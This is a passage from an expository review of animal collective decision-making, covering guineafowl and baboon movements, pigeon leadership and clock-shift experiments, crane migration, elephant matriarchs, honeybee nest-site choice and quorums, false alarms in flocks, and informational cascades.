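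Papageorgiou and Farine argue that this also reconciles the baboon studies, because who has the most influence can depend on what has just happened in the group. But it reconciles them only partly, because King's baboons stayed until the maize was gone, even though many had spent the visit at its edge. Exclusion evidently does not always give subordinates enough influence to end a visit.

### Compromise and majority choice in guineafowl

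In *Compromise or choose*, Papageorgiou, Nyaguthii and Farine (2024) repeated the olive baboon analysis on two groups of guineafowl, with GPS tags on almost all the adults. They used the same definitions of pulls and anchors, but counted movements as short as 3.5 meters because guineafowl are smaller and stay closer together. From 502,253 cases of one bird trying to lead another, they found that followers, like the baboons, compromised between similar directions, chose between very different ones, and favored the direction with more initiators.

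| | Olive baboons | Guineafowl, group 1 | Guineafowl, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle at which followers switch from compromising to choosing | 72–96° | 78–130° | About 117° |
| Lead at which followers choose the larger cluster 80% of the time | 3 animals | 8–9 birds | 4–5 birds |

Guineafowl needed a larger majority than baboons did. It is hard to tell whether the species really differ, because the half-million cases come from only two groups, and the second supplied much less data. The general pattern is better supported, since it appeared in both groups and in a distantly related animal.

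Any bird could start a movement, but males had slightly more influence. When a male and a female pulled in different directions and the follower chose one of them, it followed the male 54% of the time in one group and 55% in the other. Among birds of the same sex, rank made no detectable difference. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that high-ranking guineafowl are better at leading groups away from scattered food. The 2020 analysis did not separate the effect of rank from that of sex, and since every male outranks every female, an advantage for males would look like an advantage for high rank.

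### Voting or copying?

Animals can produce what looks like a majority vote by copying one another. Suppose guineafowl A sets off towards a river and B follows. Both are now moving away from C, so the method counts two initiators. If D heads for a hill, C has to choose between two birds going to the river and one going to the hill, even though only A and D have shown a preference of their own.

The way the researchers grouped attempts makes this more likely. If one attempt overlapped in time with a second, and the second with a third, they treated all three as simultaneous. A single guineafowl attempt lasted 2.4 minutes on average, but the combined events lasted seven. Some later initiators may therefore have been following earlier ones. If so, the majority's choices lacked the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes.

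Sankey, O'Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus of travel direction is achieved by simple copying, not voting*, tried to determine whether free-ranging goats in Namibia agree on a direction by copying or by voting. Voting here means signaling a preference before moving, as African buffalo reportedly do by facing the way they want to go while the herd rests. The researchers fitted a herd of 16 goats with collars whose magnetic sensors recorded which way each goat was facing, even when it stood still. They had complete data for ten goats and analyzed 21 departures.

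If the goats were voting, they should have turned towards their eventual direction before speeding up, whereas copying would make them do both at once. The timing fitted copying, and the researchers found no evidence that the goats voted by the way they faced.

The test would have missed some kinds of vote. Meerkats and African wild dogs call before they leave, and the group goes only if enough of them call, but a compass sensor cannot detect calls. The researchers also expected a vote by only a few goats to be harder to distinguish from copying, because most of the herd would still turn as it left. The test also covered only one herd of goats, so it is not strong evidence about baboons or guineafowl.

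To settle the question for those species, researchers would need to record which way each animal faces and what calls it makes before any of them moves, as well as when each one sets off. GPS alone cannot show which way a stationary animal is facing. It would also help to know beforehand where the animals wanted to go. Researchers could, for example, teach some of them that there is food in one place and others that there is food in another. If the group were voting, signals given before departure would predict its direction even when an animal from the minority moved first. If it were copying, the direction would depend more on who set off first.

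Animals that copy each other can still share a decision. If any member can start a movement and followers respond to how many others are going, many animals contribute to the outcome. But copying undermines the assumption that each moving animal adds a separate judgment.

### Holding food and controlling movement

A dominant guineafowl can drive another bird off a pile of seeds, but it has no similar way to make that bird wait nearby. Once enough of the others leave, the dominant bird has to choose between staying with the food and following the group. The dominant chacma male influenced where his group went, but apparently because other baboons chose to stay with him, and some occasionally went elsewhere.

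Rank and influence do coincide in some species. Dominant female meerkats had more influence than other group members over the group's speed and direction, according to *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*. Guinea and hamadryas baboons are closely related and have similar social organizations, but *Coordination during group departures and progressions in the tolerant multi-level society* reports that Guinea baboons of both sexes, including bachelor males, often start group departures successfully, whereas males dominate these decisions in hamadryas baboons.

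None of these studies shows that shared decisions led the animals to better places. Farine told Vice that decisions based on many individuals' information are typically more accurate, but cited theoretical models as support. The GPS tracks show which direction a baboon followed, but not whether it would have found more food in the direction it rejected.

No departure time was best for all the guineafowl at the seeds, because leaving early helped the excluded birds but made the dominants miss part of their meal. In Conradt and Roper's model, shared decisions usually keep the group's total loss lower than a despot's decisions would. Papageorgiou and Farine measured how fast the birds pecked at the seeds but not how much they ate at their next stop, so it is still unknown whether the group as a whole gained by leaving.

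## Pigeons, cranes and elephants: groups that follow experienced leaders

Unlike the baboons and guineafowl, homing pigeons have a known destination, their loft, so researchers can compare a flock's route with the straight line home. Migrating cranes also have a known destination, and elephants face a known danger from lions. In all three kinds of group, some members know more than the rest, who often follow them.

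### How turning delays reveal a hierarchy in pigeon flocks

Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, used the order in which pigeons turned to work out which ones were leading. They fitted 13 birds with GPS loggers that recorded positions five times a second, and tracked 15 flights by flocks of up to ten. Eleven were free flights around the loft, and four were homing flights of about 14 kilometers.

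For each pair of birds, the researchers shifted one bird's record of flight directions forwards and backwards in time until it best matched the other's. If bird B's directions best match bird A's from 0.4 seconds earlier, B seems to be copying A. About 63% of pairs had a clear leader and follower, and the followers lagged by 0.37 seconds on average.

In 12 of the 15 flights, these pairs formed a hierarchy in which a bird's leaders also led its followers. The other three flights contained loops, with A leading B, B leading C, and C leading A. Nagy and colleagues also ranked nine birds across several flights. On average, the top bird turned 0.14 seconds before the rest of the flock, and the bottom bird turned 0.20 seconds after it. Birds that led flights around the loft also tended to lead on the way home.

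Two birds might react to the same landmark, one faster than the other, so a delay between them does not prove that one copied the other. But during homing flights, pigeons responded sooner to a companion on their left than to the same companion on their right, which would be odd if they were only reacting to landmarks. Nagy and colleagues attribute this difference to the left eye's links with the side of the brain that specializes in social information.

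Birds in the middle of the hierarchy follow some companions and lead others, so influence declines gradually from top to bottom rather than belonging to a single leader.

### Speed and experience

Birds near the front of the flock tended to rank higher, with a correlation of 0.86. Nagy and colleagues also released the ranked birds alone to test whether the leaders were better navigators. Higher-ranking birds flew somewhat straighter routes, but the result was not statistically significant, even after they excluded one bird that took a very long route home.

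Speed is a better-supported explanation for which pigeon leads. *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* reports that when two birds flew together, the one that was faster when flying alone tended to lead. In a simulation, a difference in speed was enough to make one bird the leader. The faster bird gets ahead, and the one behind turns to stay with it. The evidence that pigeons with straighter routes lead is more mixed, according to Sankey (2022).

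*Lack of experience-based stratification in homing pigeon leadership hierarchies* reports that a relatively experienced bird usually ranked first in the leadership hierarchy, especially on early flights, when the gap in experience was largest. Experience did not consistently predict the other ranks.

The two explanations may overlap. A pigeon that knows the way may fly faster because it hesitates less, so a flock that follows its fastest birds would tend to follow knowledgeable ones without having to recognize them. But a fast bird that navigates poorly would lead too.

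### Giving the leader the wrong information

Earlier models predicted that a leader's mistakes would pass down a hierarchy like the pigeons'. Watts and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Misinformed leaders lose influence over pigeon flocks*, using eight flocks of five birds they had trained to fly home from a nearby village.

The researchers misled the pigeons by shifting the birds' internal clocks. A pigeon can find a direction from the sun's position, but only if it knows the time of day. The researchers kept birds in a light-tight room where the artificial day ran a few hours out of step with the real one. The sun's direction changes by about 15 degrees an hour on average, so a clock three hours wrong would shift a bird's course by roughly 45 degrees.

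Audubon's *In Homing Pigeon Flocks, Bad Bosses Quickly Get Demoted* describes two flights with every bird shifted, two with only the leader shifted, and two normal flights. When every bird was shifted, the flocks strayed far from their usual route, and one headed back towards the release site before recovering. When only the leader was shifted, the flocks generally stayed on course.

The misinformed leaders also lost influence. They spent less time in front, and the others copied their turns less. Five of the eight lost the top rank on their first shifted flight, and all eight did on their second. The leader's error therefore did not spread through the flock as the models had predicted.

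How the flocks avoided it is less clear. The followers may have ignored the leader because its course conflicted with what they knew, or the leader may have noticed that the others disagreed and started following them. Watts told Audubon that she was not sure which had happened, and both would produce the same GPS tracks. The difference matters because followers that ignore a bad leader protect the flock even when the leader is sure of itself, while a flock that relies on its leader to step down is protected only when the leader doubts itself. Watts hoped to test a leader that was misinformed but certain.

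The jet lag might also have slowed the leaders down, and they could then have lost their position regardless of what they knew. Some changes of leader would happen anyway. Watts's thesis, *Mechanisms underlying navigational leadership hierarchies* (2016), reports that hierarchies remained stable over long periods only in flocks whose members differed greatly in age and experience. To find out how much the leader's rank mattered, researchers could shift the clock of a low-ranking bird instead. If the flock stayed on course equally well, this would suggest that four well-informed birds can correct a single companion of any rank.

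The test also favored the flock, because all four followers had flown the route before. Pigeons learn the landmarks along a familiar route, and a shifted clock does not change those landmarks, so the leader could have used them to notice its own error. The experiment does not show what happens when a misinformed leader is the only bird that has made the journey.

### Do larger flocks navigate better?

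If followers can correct a leader, a larger flock should do this better because it has more knowledge to draw on. Santos, Przybyzin and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Collective Decision-Making in Homing Pigeons*. They released flocks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 pigeons, drawn arbitrarily from a pool of 66, at ten unfamiliar sites 5 to 20 kilometers from the loft. Pigeons usually circle before they set off. The researchers timed this circling and recorded the direction in which each flock disappeared from view.

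Larger flocks circled for longer. The extra time closely tracked the number of pairs in the flock, which suggests that the birds influenced one another before they left. But larger flocks did not choose better directions.

| Flock size | Possible pairs | Consistency of departure directions (1 = all the same, 0 = no overall direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.71 |
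| 20 | 190 | 0.60 |

Santos and colleagues conclude that the birds probably used the circling time to settle on leaders, which they chose for something other than navigational skill. The researchers reason that larger flocks should have been more accurate if the birds had pooled their directions.

That explanation fits the speed results, but the experiment does not establish it. With about ten releases of each group size, a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed. The birds were also on unfamiliar ground and may all have relied on the same misleading cue. In Kao and Couzin's model, this can make larger groups less accurate.

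Later studies did find an advantage for larger flocks. Sasaki, Masuda and Mann (2022), in *Empirical test of the many-wrongs hypothesis reveals weighted averaging of individual routes*, found that larger pigeon flocks flew shorter routes home. A flock's route was a weighted average of its members' routes, and birds that repeated their own routes more faithfully when flying alone had more influence. These pigeons already had their own routes, so they had more knowledge to pool than birds released somewhere new.

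*The wisdom of crowds emerges in flocks of thousands of migrating songbirds* (Morford, Lewin and colleagues, 2026) used 23 years of weather radar data to follow 13,577 flocks of swallows and martins as they left their roosts around the Great Lakes. Most flocks contained between 1,000 and 10,000 birds. The researchers did not know where each flock was trying to go, so they measured how far its direction deviated from the average direction of all the flocks. The spread of directions (the circular standard deviation) was 82 degrees for the smallest quarter of flocks and 70 degrees for the largest quarter.

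Flock size had a small effect, explaining less than 1% of the variation in error between flocks. An effect this weak would have been almost impossible to detect in the 39 releases that Santos and colleagues analyzed. Morford and colleagues think the birds' individual errors averaged out, but they cannot rule out other mechanisms. For example, a larger flock is more likely to contain an exceptionally good navigator, and the radar cannot show whether the others followed it.

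### What inexperienced pigeons contribute

Another drawback of following an experienced bird is that pigeons tend to keep flying a route they have learned, even when a shorter one exists. In *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons*, Valentini, Pavlic and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed an experiment by Sasaki and Biro in which newcomers regularly replaced experienced birds.

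Each of ten chains began with one pigeon flying home alone 12 times from the same site. That pigeon then made 12 flights with a partner that had never flown the route. The experimenters next replaced the first bird with another new to the route, and continued like this for five generations. For comparison, nine single birds and six fixed pairs each made 60 flights.

Performance dropped whenever a naive bird joined, then recovered and continued to improve. The chains eventually reached an efficiency of 0.92, meaning that the straight-line distance was 92% of the distance flown. Single birds reached 0.83 and fixed pairs 0.85. At those efficiencies, to cover 10 kilometers in a straight line, the chains would fly about 10.9 kilometers, single birds about 12.0 and fixed pairs about 11.8.

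Valentini and colleagues wanted to know which bird was responsible. They counted a pair as exploring when it was more than 300 meters from the route of its previous flight. They also measured how much better they could predict a bird's next turn from both birds' behavior than from that bird's own recent turns alone. Influence went both ways, and each bird's behavior explained about a fifth of the uncertainty in the other's next turn.

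On a new pair's first flight, the naive bird started 70.5% of the bouts of exploration. After that, the two birds were about equally likely to start one, and they led for similar shares of the time when exploring and when following the known route. The naive bird's arrival therefore seems to have prompted both birds to search again, rather than just supplying new ideas for an experienced leader to accept or reject.

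More exploration may only partly explain why the chains did better. After the first generation, the chains explored on 32.9% of the route on average, compared with 29.3% for fixed pairs. This difference is small, though it was larger when the researchers compared each flight with the last one of the previous generation. Averaging the two birds' routes could also help. If one bird's route bends a kilometer to the east and the other's bends a kilometer to the west, a path midway between them is straighter than either. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* describes a simulation of such chains in which each pair flies a weighted average of its members' routes, and neither bird has to judge which sections are better.

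### Cranes that fly with an older bird

Whooping cranes provide some of the best evidence for relying on a group's most experienced member. *Social learning of migratory performance* (Mueller et al., 2013) analyzed eight years of migrations by a population reintroduced to eastern North America. All the cranes hatched in captivity and followed an ultralight aircraft from Wisconsin to Florida on their first autumn migration. On later migrations they flew without it, alone or in groups.

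The researchers measured how far the cranes strayed from a straight line between the two ends of the journey. One-year-olds that flew without older birds strayed by 97 kilometers on average, while those that flew with older birds strayed by less than 64. Groups strayed less when their oldest bird was older, and seven more years of experience reduced the deviation by 38%. Genetic relatedness and group size made no detectable difference. A group of young cranes would therefore stray less if one old bird joined it than if several more young ones did.

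Every crane had the same artificial introduction to the route, so differences in what their parents taught them cannot explain the result. But the researchers did not assign birds to groups, and if poor navigators die young, the older cranes may have been better from the start rather than having learned more. Following them would still be useful. The tracks also do not show which bird was leading at each moment, and a straight route is not necessarily the best one if a detour leads to a safer place to rest.

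### Elephant families that hear lions

An elephant family consists of related females and their young, led by the oldest female, the matriarch. In 2011, Karen McComb and colleagues tested whether older matriarchs make better decisions about danger. They played recorded lion roars to about forty families in Amboseli National Park in Kenya, varying the number of lions (one or three) and their sex.

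*Social Disruption Impairs Predatory Threat Assessment in African Elephants* (Shannon, Cordes and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which the researchers used again in a later comparison. The loudspeaker was about 100 meters from the family, and the roars lasted about 40 seconds. The researchers filmed the elephants and noted whether and how quickly they bunched together defensively, and whether the matriarch was still listening with her ears held out more than three minutes later. They waited at least a week before testing the same family again, so that the elephants would not get used to the recordings.

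Families of all kinds reacted more strongly to three lions than to one. The matriarch's age mattered in the harder task of telling male lions from females. The University of Sussex's *How female wisdom in old age helps elephants survive* explains that males are over 50% larger and that a single male can kill a young elephant, whereas females usually succeed only in large groups. Families with younger matriarchs typically reacted too weakly to male roars. Sensitivity increased with the matriarch's age and was greatest among those over 60.

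This pattern fits the idea that elephants learn about lions over a lifetime and that their families benefit from that knowledge. The researchers could choose which roars to play but not which matriarch led each family, so families with old matriarchs may have differed in other ways. They measured how the elephants reacted, but not how many calves survived.

Age can also predict leadership in elephants for reasons other than knowledge. *Importance of old bulls* reports that mature males tend to walk at the front of all-male groups. They may lead because they know more, but they might also walk faster because they are larger. The lion experiment avoids this problem because it tests how well a family distinguishes threats, rather than who walks in front.

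### When following pays

Following a leader can make a group more accurate only if the leader knows something the followers do not. An old crane has migrated more often, and an old elephant matriarch has encountered lions more often. Followers should also be able to stop following when the leader is wrong, as the pigeons could. It also helps that the members of these groups want much the same outcome. A pigeon that follows a better navigator gets home sooner, whereas a guineafowl that waited for a dominant bird to finish eating would go hungry.

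Being able to stop following is useful only if followers can tell good leadership from bad. The leader in the models picks the better of two options 85% of the time. If followers reject half of the leader's bad choices and none of the good ones, the group is right 92.5% of the time. But if they also reject one in ten of the good choices, the group is right only 84% of the time, slightly less than the 85% it would achieve by always obeying. To do better than always obeying, followers of this leader must be more than 5.7 times as likely to reject a bad choice as a good one, because the leader makes 5.7 good choices for every bad one.

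Watts's pigeons could probably make this distinction, since the followers had all flown the route. Young elephants that have rarely met a lion, and cranes on an early migration, would be less able to overrule their leaders. The groups that depend most on a leader's knowledge may therefore be the least able to notice the leader's mistakes. Neither McComb's team nor Mueller's gave the most experienced animal false information, so it is unknown whether the others would have corrected it.

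### What a group loses when its leader dies

When an old matriarch dies, how much knowledge her family immediately loses depends on who takes over. A successor of nearly the same age may know almost as much. If the next-oldest female is decades younger, McComb's results suggest that the family will tend to underestimate the threat from male lions. This is an inference from comparing different families, since the study did not follow the same families before and after a death.

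The younger animals also lose someone to learn from. Shannon and colleagues compared elephants in Amboseli with those in Pilanesberg National Park in South Africa, where the population began with orphans. Between 1981 and 1993, managers moved 76 elephants under ten years old there after culls in Kruger National Park had killed adults in their families. The only older animals introduced with them were two 19-year-old females. The orphans commonly formed groups with unrelated animals.

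The researchers tested 25 families in Amboseli and 15 in Pilanesberg, all with matriarchs aged 50 or under. Amboseli families were more likely to bunch when they heard three lions than when they heard one. In Pilanesberg, the researchers found no clear difference. Pilanesberg families bunched in 57% of tests, compared with 40% in Amboseli, so they were not less fearful. They seem to have been wary of lions in general, but worse at judging how dangerous a particular group was.

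The evidence for that last point is suggestive at best. The researchers analyzed the two parks separately, and the uncertainty ranges for the estimated effects of hearing three lions overlapped considerably. A statistically significant effect in only one park does not show that the parks differ. An earlier study of the same two populations, *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling*, compared them directly, using calls that simulated elephants of different ages. Amboseli families bunched more in response to older callers, which represented more dominant animals, and this response to age was significantly weaker in Pilanesberg.

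Neither study isolates the effect of losing knowledge. The orphans had also lived through a cull and a move to an unfamiliar reserve, and the trauma could have affected their responses to threats for decades. The results also don't show the effect of a single matriarch's death, because these elephants lost nearly all their elders at once.

A group loses less when its leader leaves if others have already learned from that leader. In the pigeon chains, each experienced bird left only after 12 flights with its successor, and the routes kept improving over the generations. The reintroduced cranes had no experienced birds to follow at first, so people had to guide them with an aircraft. Once some cranes had grown old, younger birds could follow them instead.

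## Honeybee swarms and alarmed flocks: how errors are filtered or spread

Cranes and elephants can follow an older animal that knows more than they do, but a honeybee swarm looking for a nest and a flock of shorebirds feeding on a mudflat have no such member. Any bee can advertise a bad site, any bird can take off at the sight of a harmless crow, and others may copy the mistake. Swarms usually choose well, but many flocks flee several times a day when there is no threat.

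### How scout bees choose a nest

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and this swarm of up to 10,000 bees clusters on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow tree. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how the scouts choose one.

A scout that finds a suitable cavity inspects it, flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The dance repeats a circuit that signals the site's direction and distance. A scout may perform 100 circuits or more for an excellent site but only about a dozen for a mediocre one. More circuits attract more recruits, so scouts gather faster at better sites.

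Honeybee scouts recruited by a dance inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they also judge it worthwhile. Suppose each dancer attracts three recruits. If recruits danced without checking, one scout's overestimate of a poor cavity would produce 3 new dancers, then 9, then 27. If they inspect the cavity and only one in five makes the same misjudgment, each dancer produces 0.6 new dancers on average, and support dies out. At a good cavity that four in five recruits approve, each dancer produces 2.4, and support grows. Inspection would not help with a flaw that no scout can detect, because all of them would make the same error.

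Support for a site also fades. Each time a scout returns from revisiting her site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits, until she stops dancing. A scout that starts with 90 circuits dances 315 in total (90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15), while one that starts with 30 dances 45 (30 + 15), so a threefold difference in the first dance becomes sevenfold overall. Because every scout eventually stops, a site keeps its support only if new scouts continue to approve it, and a mediocre site found early has no lasting advantage.

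Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, tested how well this works on a nearly treeless island off Maine, where swarms had few natural cavities to choose from. They offered each swarm five nest boxes, one of 40 liters and four of 15. The people counting bees at the boxes did not know which was best. Four of five swarms chose the large box, although scouts never found it first. In one trial, they found a small box almost four hours before the large one. If swarms chose among the boxes at random, the chance that at least four of five would choose the large one would be less than 1%. However, five trials are too few to estimate the error rate, and the difference between the boxes was large.

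A preliminary trial showed that a swarm can also abandon a site it has begun to favor. Scouts were gathering at a 40-liter box and mostly ignoring a 15-liter one when Seeley and Buhrman enlarged the 40-liter box's entrance. Bees dislike large entrances, and the number of scouts there fell immediately. Within an hour the swarm took off towards the smaller box. Scouts that keep revisiting a site can notice when it gets worse.

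### How stop signals break a tie

Two good sites can attract equal support, and a swarm that cannot settle on one may never leave. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts also give stop signals to bees dancing for rival sites. A scout butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. One stop signal rarely ends a dance, but several together make the dancer likely to quit.

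The researchers gave each of two swarms a choice between two identical boxes, and marked visiting scouts with pink paint at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, the bias disappeared, and dancers received 185 signals from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own. By then the signals were shutting down all dancing, which probably helps get every scout back to the cluster before takeoff. In two other swarms that were offered only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals during the decision period, compared with 66% when there were two boxes.

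A model of nest choice in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* combines recruitment, loss of support and stop signals in one equation:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = γᵢ*x*ᵤ − αᵢ*x*ᵢ + ρᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of scouts committed to site *i*, and *x*ᵤ is the share committed to none. The four terms represent scouts that discover the site on their own, scouts that abandon it, scouts recruited by dancers, and scouts silenced by stop signals from supporters of rival sites.

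If stop signals pass only between rivals and are equally effective in both directions, they silence the same number of scouts on each side, which is a larger share of the smaller side. Suppose 60 scouts support site A and 40 support an equally good site B. If each side loses 12, A leads by 48 to 28. If the 24 silenced scouts then join the two sites in proportion to their support, the lead grows to about 63 to 37. If scouts instead signaled to every dancer they met, each side would lose the same fraction and A's lead would stay at three to two. Because scouts are equally likely to discover either site, new discoveries would then move the swarm back towards a tie.

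Seeley and colleagues' mathematical analysis agrees. Stop signals aimed at rivals break a deadlock if they are frequent enough, and indiscriminate ones do not.

Stop signals carry little information about which site is better. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most scouts that visit a site visit only one, so a scout that gives a stop signal is usually opposing a site she has never seen. In the model, the swarm can be expected to choose the better of two sites only if they differ enough in quality. Stop signals therefore mainly help the swarm reach a decision, and the decision's accuracy comes from the scouts' inspections and dances.

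### What the quorum costs

Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, found that scouts start preparing a swarm for takeoff once about 10 to 15 or more bees are at one site at the same time, without waiting for all the dancers to favor that site. The scouts begin a high-pitched piping, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. In one swarm, the piping started while the dancing was split almost evenly between two boxes. Biologists had long assumed that scouts waited for consensus, because most swarms take off after all the dancers have come to favor one site.

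Researchers later delayed the quorum without making the site less attractive by putting five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out among them. The four swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave after discovering the site, compared with 196 minutes when there was only one box. When 15 scouts are at a site, about 150 are visiting it in total, because scouts spend most of their time at the cluster.

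A higher quorum makes a decision more accurate but slower. Suppose a new scout commits to one of two sites every ten minutes, each scout independently picks the better site 60% of the time, and the swarm leaves for the first site to reach the quorum. With a quorum of 15, the swarm decides after 15 to 29 scouts have committed. It always chooses the site that a majority of 29 scouts would choose, so Condorcet's formula gives its accuracy.

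| Quorum | Chance of choosing the better site | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 73% | 50 to 90 minutes |
| 15 | 86% | 2.5 to 5 hours |
| 30 | 94% | 5 to 10 hours |

Raising the quorum from 5 to 15 adds 13 percentage points, while raising it from 15 to 30 adds only 8 and takes several more hours, which the swarm spends exposed on a branch. Real scouts are not fully independent, since dances influence which site they visit, but Seeley, Visscher and Passino found the same trade-off in a more realistic simulation. A quorum of 15 to 20 gave a good balance, close to the 10 to 20 bees they observed. They conclude that natural selection has tuned the quorum. The match between simulation and observation supports this, though what counts as a good balance depends on how much each hour of delay harms a swarm.

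The rate at which dances fade involves a similar compromise. In the simulation, swarms took longer to decide when dances faded faster than they do in nature. When dances faded more slowly, two sites often reached a quorum and the decision split.

Real swarms have another safeguard in the warm-up before takeoff, which usually takes an hour or more, during which the remaining disagreement tends to die out. If a swarm takes off while scouts are still dancing strongly for different sites, it fails to fly away and has to settle again.

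### Why birds flee from nothing

A bird that sees its neighbor take off has only seconds to decide whether to follow. *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals* (Gray and Webster, 2023) reviews how often animals call or flee when there is no threat.

| Species | Share of alarms that were false | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Willow tit (alarm calls) | 81% | Not known |
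| Redshank | Over 75% | 2 |
| Semipalmated sandpiper | Over 75% | 60 |
| Guianan cock-of-the-rock | 74% | 0.32 |
| Greylag goose | Over 50% | 0.76 |

These shares may be somewhat too high, because an observer can miss a predator that the birds saw. Comparable figures for other animals are scarce.

Following a neighbor can be sensible even if most alarms are false. If a quarter of alarms are real, and a bird that ignores a real attack has a 1 in 50 chance of being the one that dies, then ignoring an alarm carries a 1 in 200 risk of death. Greylag geese lose about 19 minutes of feeding to each false alarm, so a goose facing these odds would lose roughly 60 hours of feeding for each death it avoided. That is worthwhile unless food is desperately short. Fleeing is less worthwhile when it takes more energy. Sandpipers can double their weight while preparing to migrate, which makes flight harder,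 and they have fewer false alarms once they are heavier, although other conditions also change over those weeks.

Copying also spreads a warning faster than checking would. In one study of silversides, a small fish, a startle response traveled through the shoal at 15 meters per second, although the fish could swim at only about one meter per second. A fish on the far side could begin to escape before the predator reached it, but only because the fish in between reacted without first looking for the predator.

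Some researchers doubt that false alarms are harmful mistakes. According to the "fire-drill hypothesis", which Encyclopedia.pub summarizes, false alarms let birds practice escaping when it is safest, with no predator present. Gray and Webster reply that if false alarms were beneficial, it would be hard to explain why so many species have evolved ways to stop them from spreading. Birds could both benefit from the practice and lose feeding time, but nobody has yet measured one effect against the other.

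False alarms can also be deliberate. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls, including imitations of other species' calls, and steals the food that fleeing animals leave behind. The victims' readiness to flee usually protects them, but here it lets the drongo control what they do.

### How flocks and schools damp false alarms

Animals in a group can limit false alarms by waiting until several neighbors flee. When several redshanks take off at once, the rest of the flock leaves immediately, but the others hesitate when only one does, apparently to look for the cause.

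If birds make mistakes independently, even a very low threshold, such as waiting for two birds to flee, removes most false alarms. Suppose each of 100 birds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fleeing from nothing in any given minute. At least one bird will flee in 9.5% of minutes, but at least two will flee in less than 0.5%. If a real hawk appears and each bird has a 10% chance of spotting it, at least two will spot it 99.97% of the time. A flock that waits for two birds therefore avoids about 95% of its false alarms and misses almost no real attacks.

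Real flocks would benefit less, because mistakes are often correlated. Redshanks sometimes mistake a crow for a hawk, and the same crow can fool several birds. Waiting is also risky, since redshanks hesitated after a single departure even when the attack was real. *Escape response delays in wintering redshank, Tringa totanus, flocks* (2005) discusses whether such delays help birds avoid unnecessary flights or simply reflect the time they need to notice an alarm, and both could be true.

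Thresholds may explain why false alarms become more common in larger groups of some species but not others. A larger flock contains more birds that could make a mistake. False alarms increase with group size in sandpipers and the cock-of-the-rock, which seem to copy most alarms, but not in redshanks. This pattern fits Gray and Webster's explanation, but the species also differ in habitat, predators and activity, and larger groups often suffer more real attacks.

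Oystercatchers show the clearest threshold, in a decision that involves no alarm. *Quorum decision making coordinates group departure decisions in Eurasian oystercatchers, Haematopus ostralegus* (2023) reports that as high tide approached, resting oystercatchers often ignored single birds leaving, but became much more likely to join once about ten had left. The birds have time to wait for ten departures when the tide is rising, but they would have much less time if a hawk attacked.

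Igic, Ratnayake and colleagues (2019), in *Eavesdropping magpies respond to the number of heterospecifics giving alarm calls*, tested whether the number of callers affects how magpies respond to an alarm. They lured wild Australian magpies with grated cheese and played recorded alarm calls of noisy miners, another local bird, from speakers behind them. Magpies responded more strongly to two callers than to one. In a second experiment, they responded about equally to two callers of the same species and two of different species. The researchers had expected different species to be more convincing, partly because they might make different mistakes. The magpies seem to have taken account of how many birds called, but not how independent the callers were.

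Vervet monkeys, marmots and ground squirrels also learn to respond less to individuals whose past alarms were unreliable. A vervet that has learned to ignore one type of call from an unreliable monkey also ignores a different call from that monkey, as The Conversation's *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none* explains.

Reef fish limit the spread of false alarms by adjusting how strongly they respond to movement, without counting or recognizing individuals. Fahimipour and colleagues (2023), in *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation*, filmed mixed groups of fish feeding on a reef in French Polynesia and reconstructed what each fish could see before it fled or stayed. Fish often bolted when there was no predator, but these alarms rarely spread to more than a few others. Fish became less sensitive after seeing a lot of movement and more sensitive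 after seeing little, rather than simply averaging their neighbors' movements as earlier theories had proposed. A sudden dash therefore has less effect in a group where fish are constantly darting about than in a calm one.

The researchers inferred this rule by fitting models to the fish's behavior, not by manipulating the fish's sensitivity. A system that dampens false alarms must also let real ones through. *The case against efficiency* (2026) notes that real alarms, unlike false ones, can set off entire schools. When golden shiners, another schooling fish, detect a chemical that signals danger, they move closer together. This changes what each fish can see and helps alarms spread further.

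*Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (2026) compared guppies from lines bred under predation with control fish in a learning task, where other fish demonstrated either the right or the wrong choice. Among the fish that learned the task, only the controls were affected by whether the demonstrators were right. The researchers had expected the opposite. Living with predators therefore does not necessarily make animals rely more on one another. But the task involved little risk, so the result does not show how the same fish would respond to an alarm.

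### Informational cascades

Copying one another can lead animals to make mistakes even when they have time to think and weigh the evidence perfectly. Economists call this an informational cascade. It can occur when individuals choose in turn and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not what they knew.

Suppose birds choose one at a time between an eastern and a western feeding site. East is better, but each bird has only a private impression, which is right 70% of the time. A bird follows its impression if the evidence is otherwise evenly balanced.

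1. The first bird's impression is wrong, and it flies west.
2. The second bird's impression is also wrong, and it flies west too.
3. The third bird's impression favors east. But it can infer that the first two both favored west, and two impressions outweigh one. It flies west.
4. The fourth bird's impression also favors east. It knows that the third bird would have gone west in any case, so that choice is no evidence. It still has two impressions against its own, and flies west.

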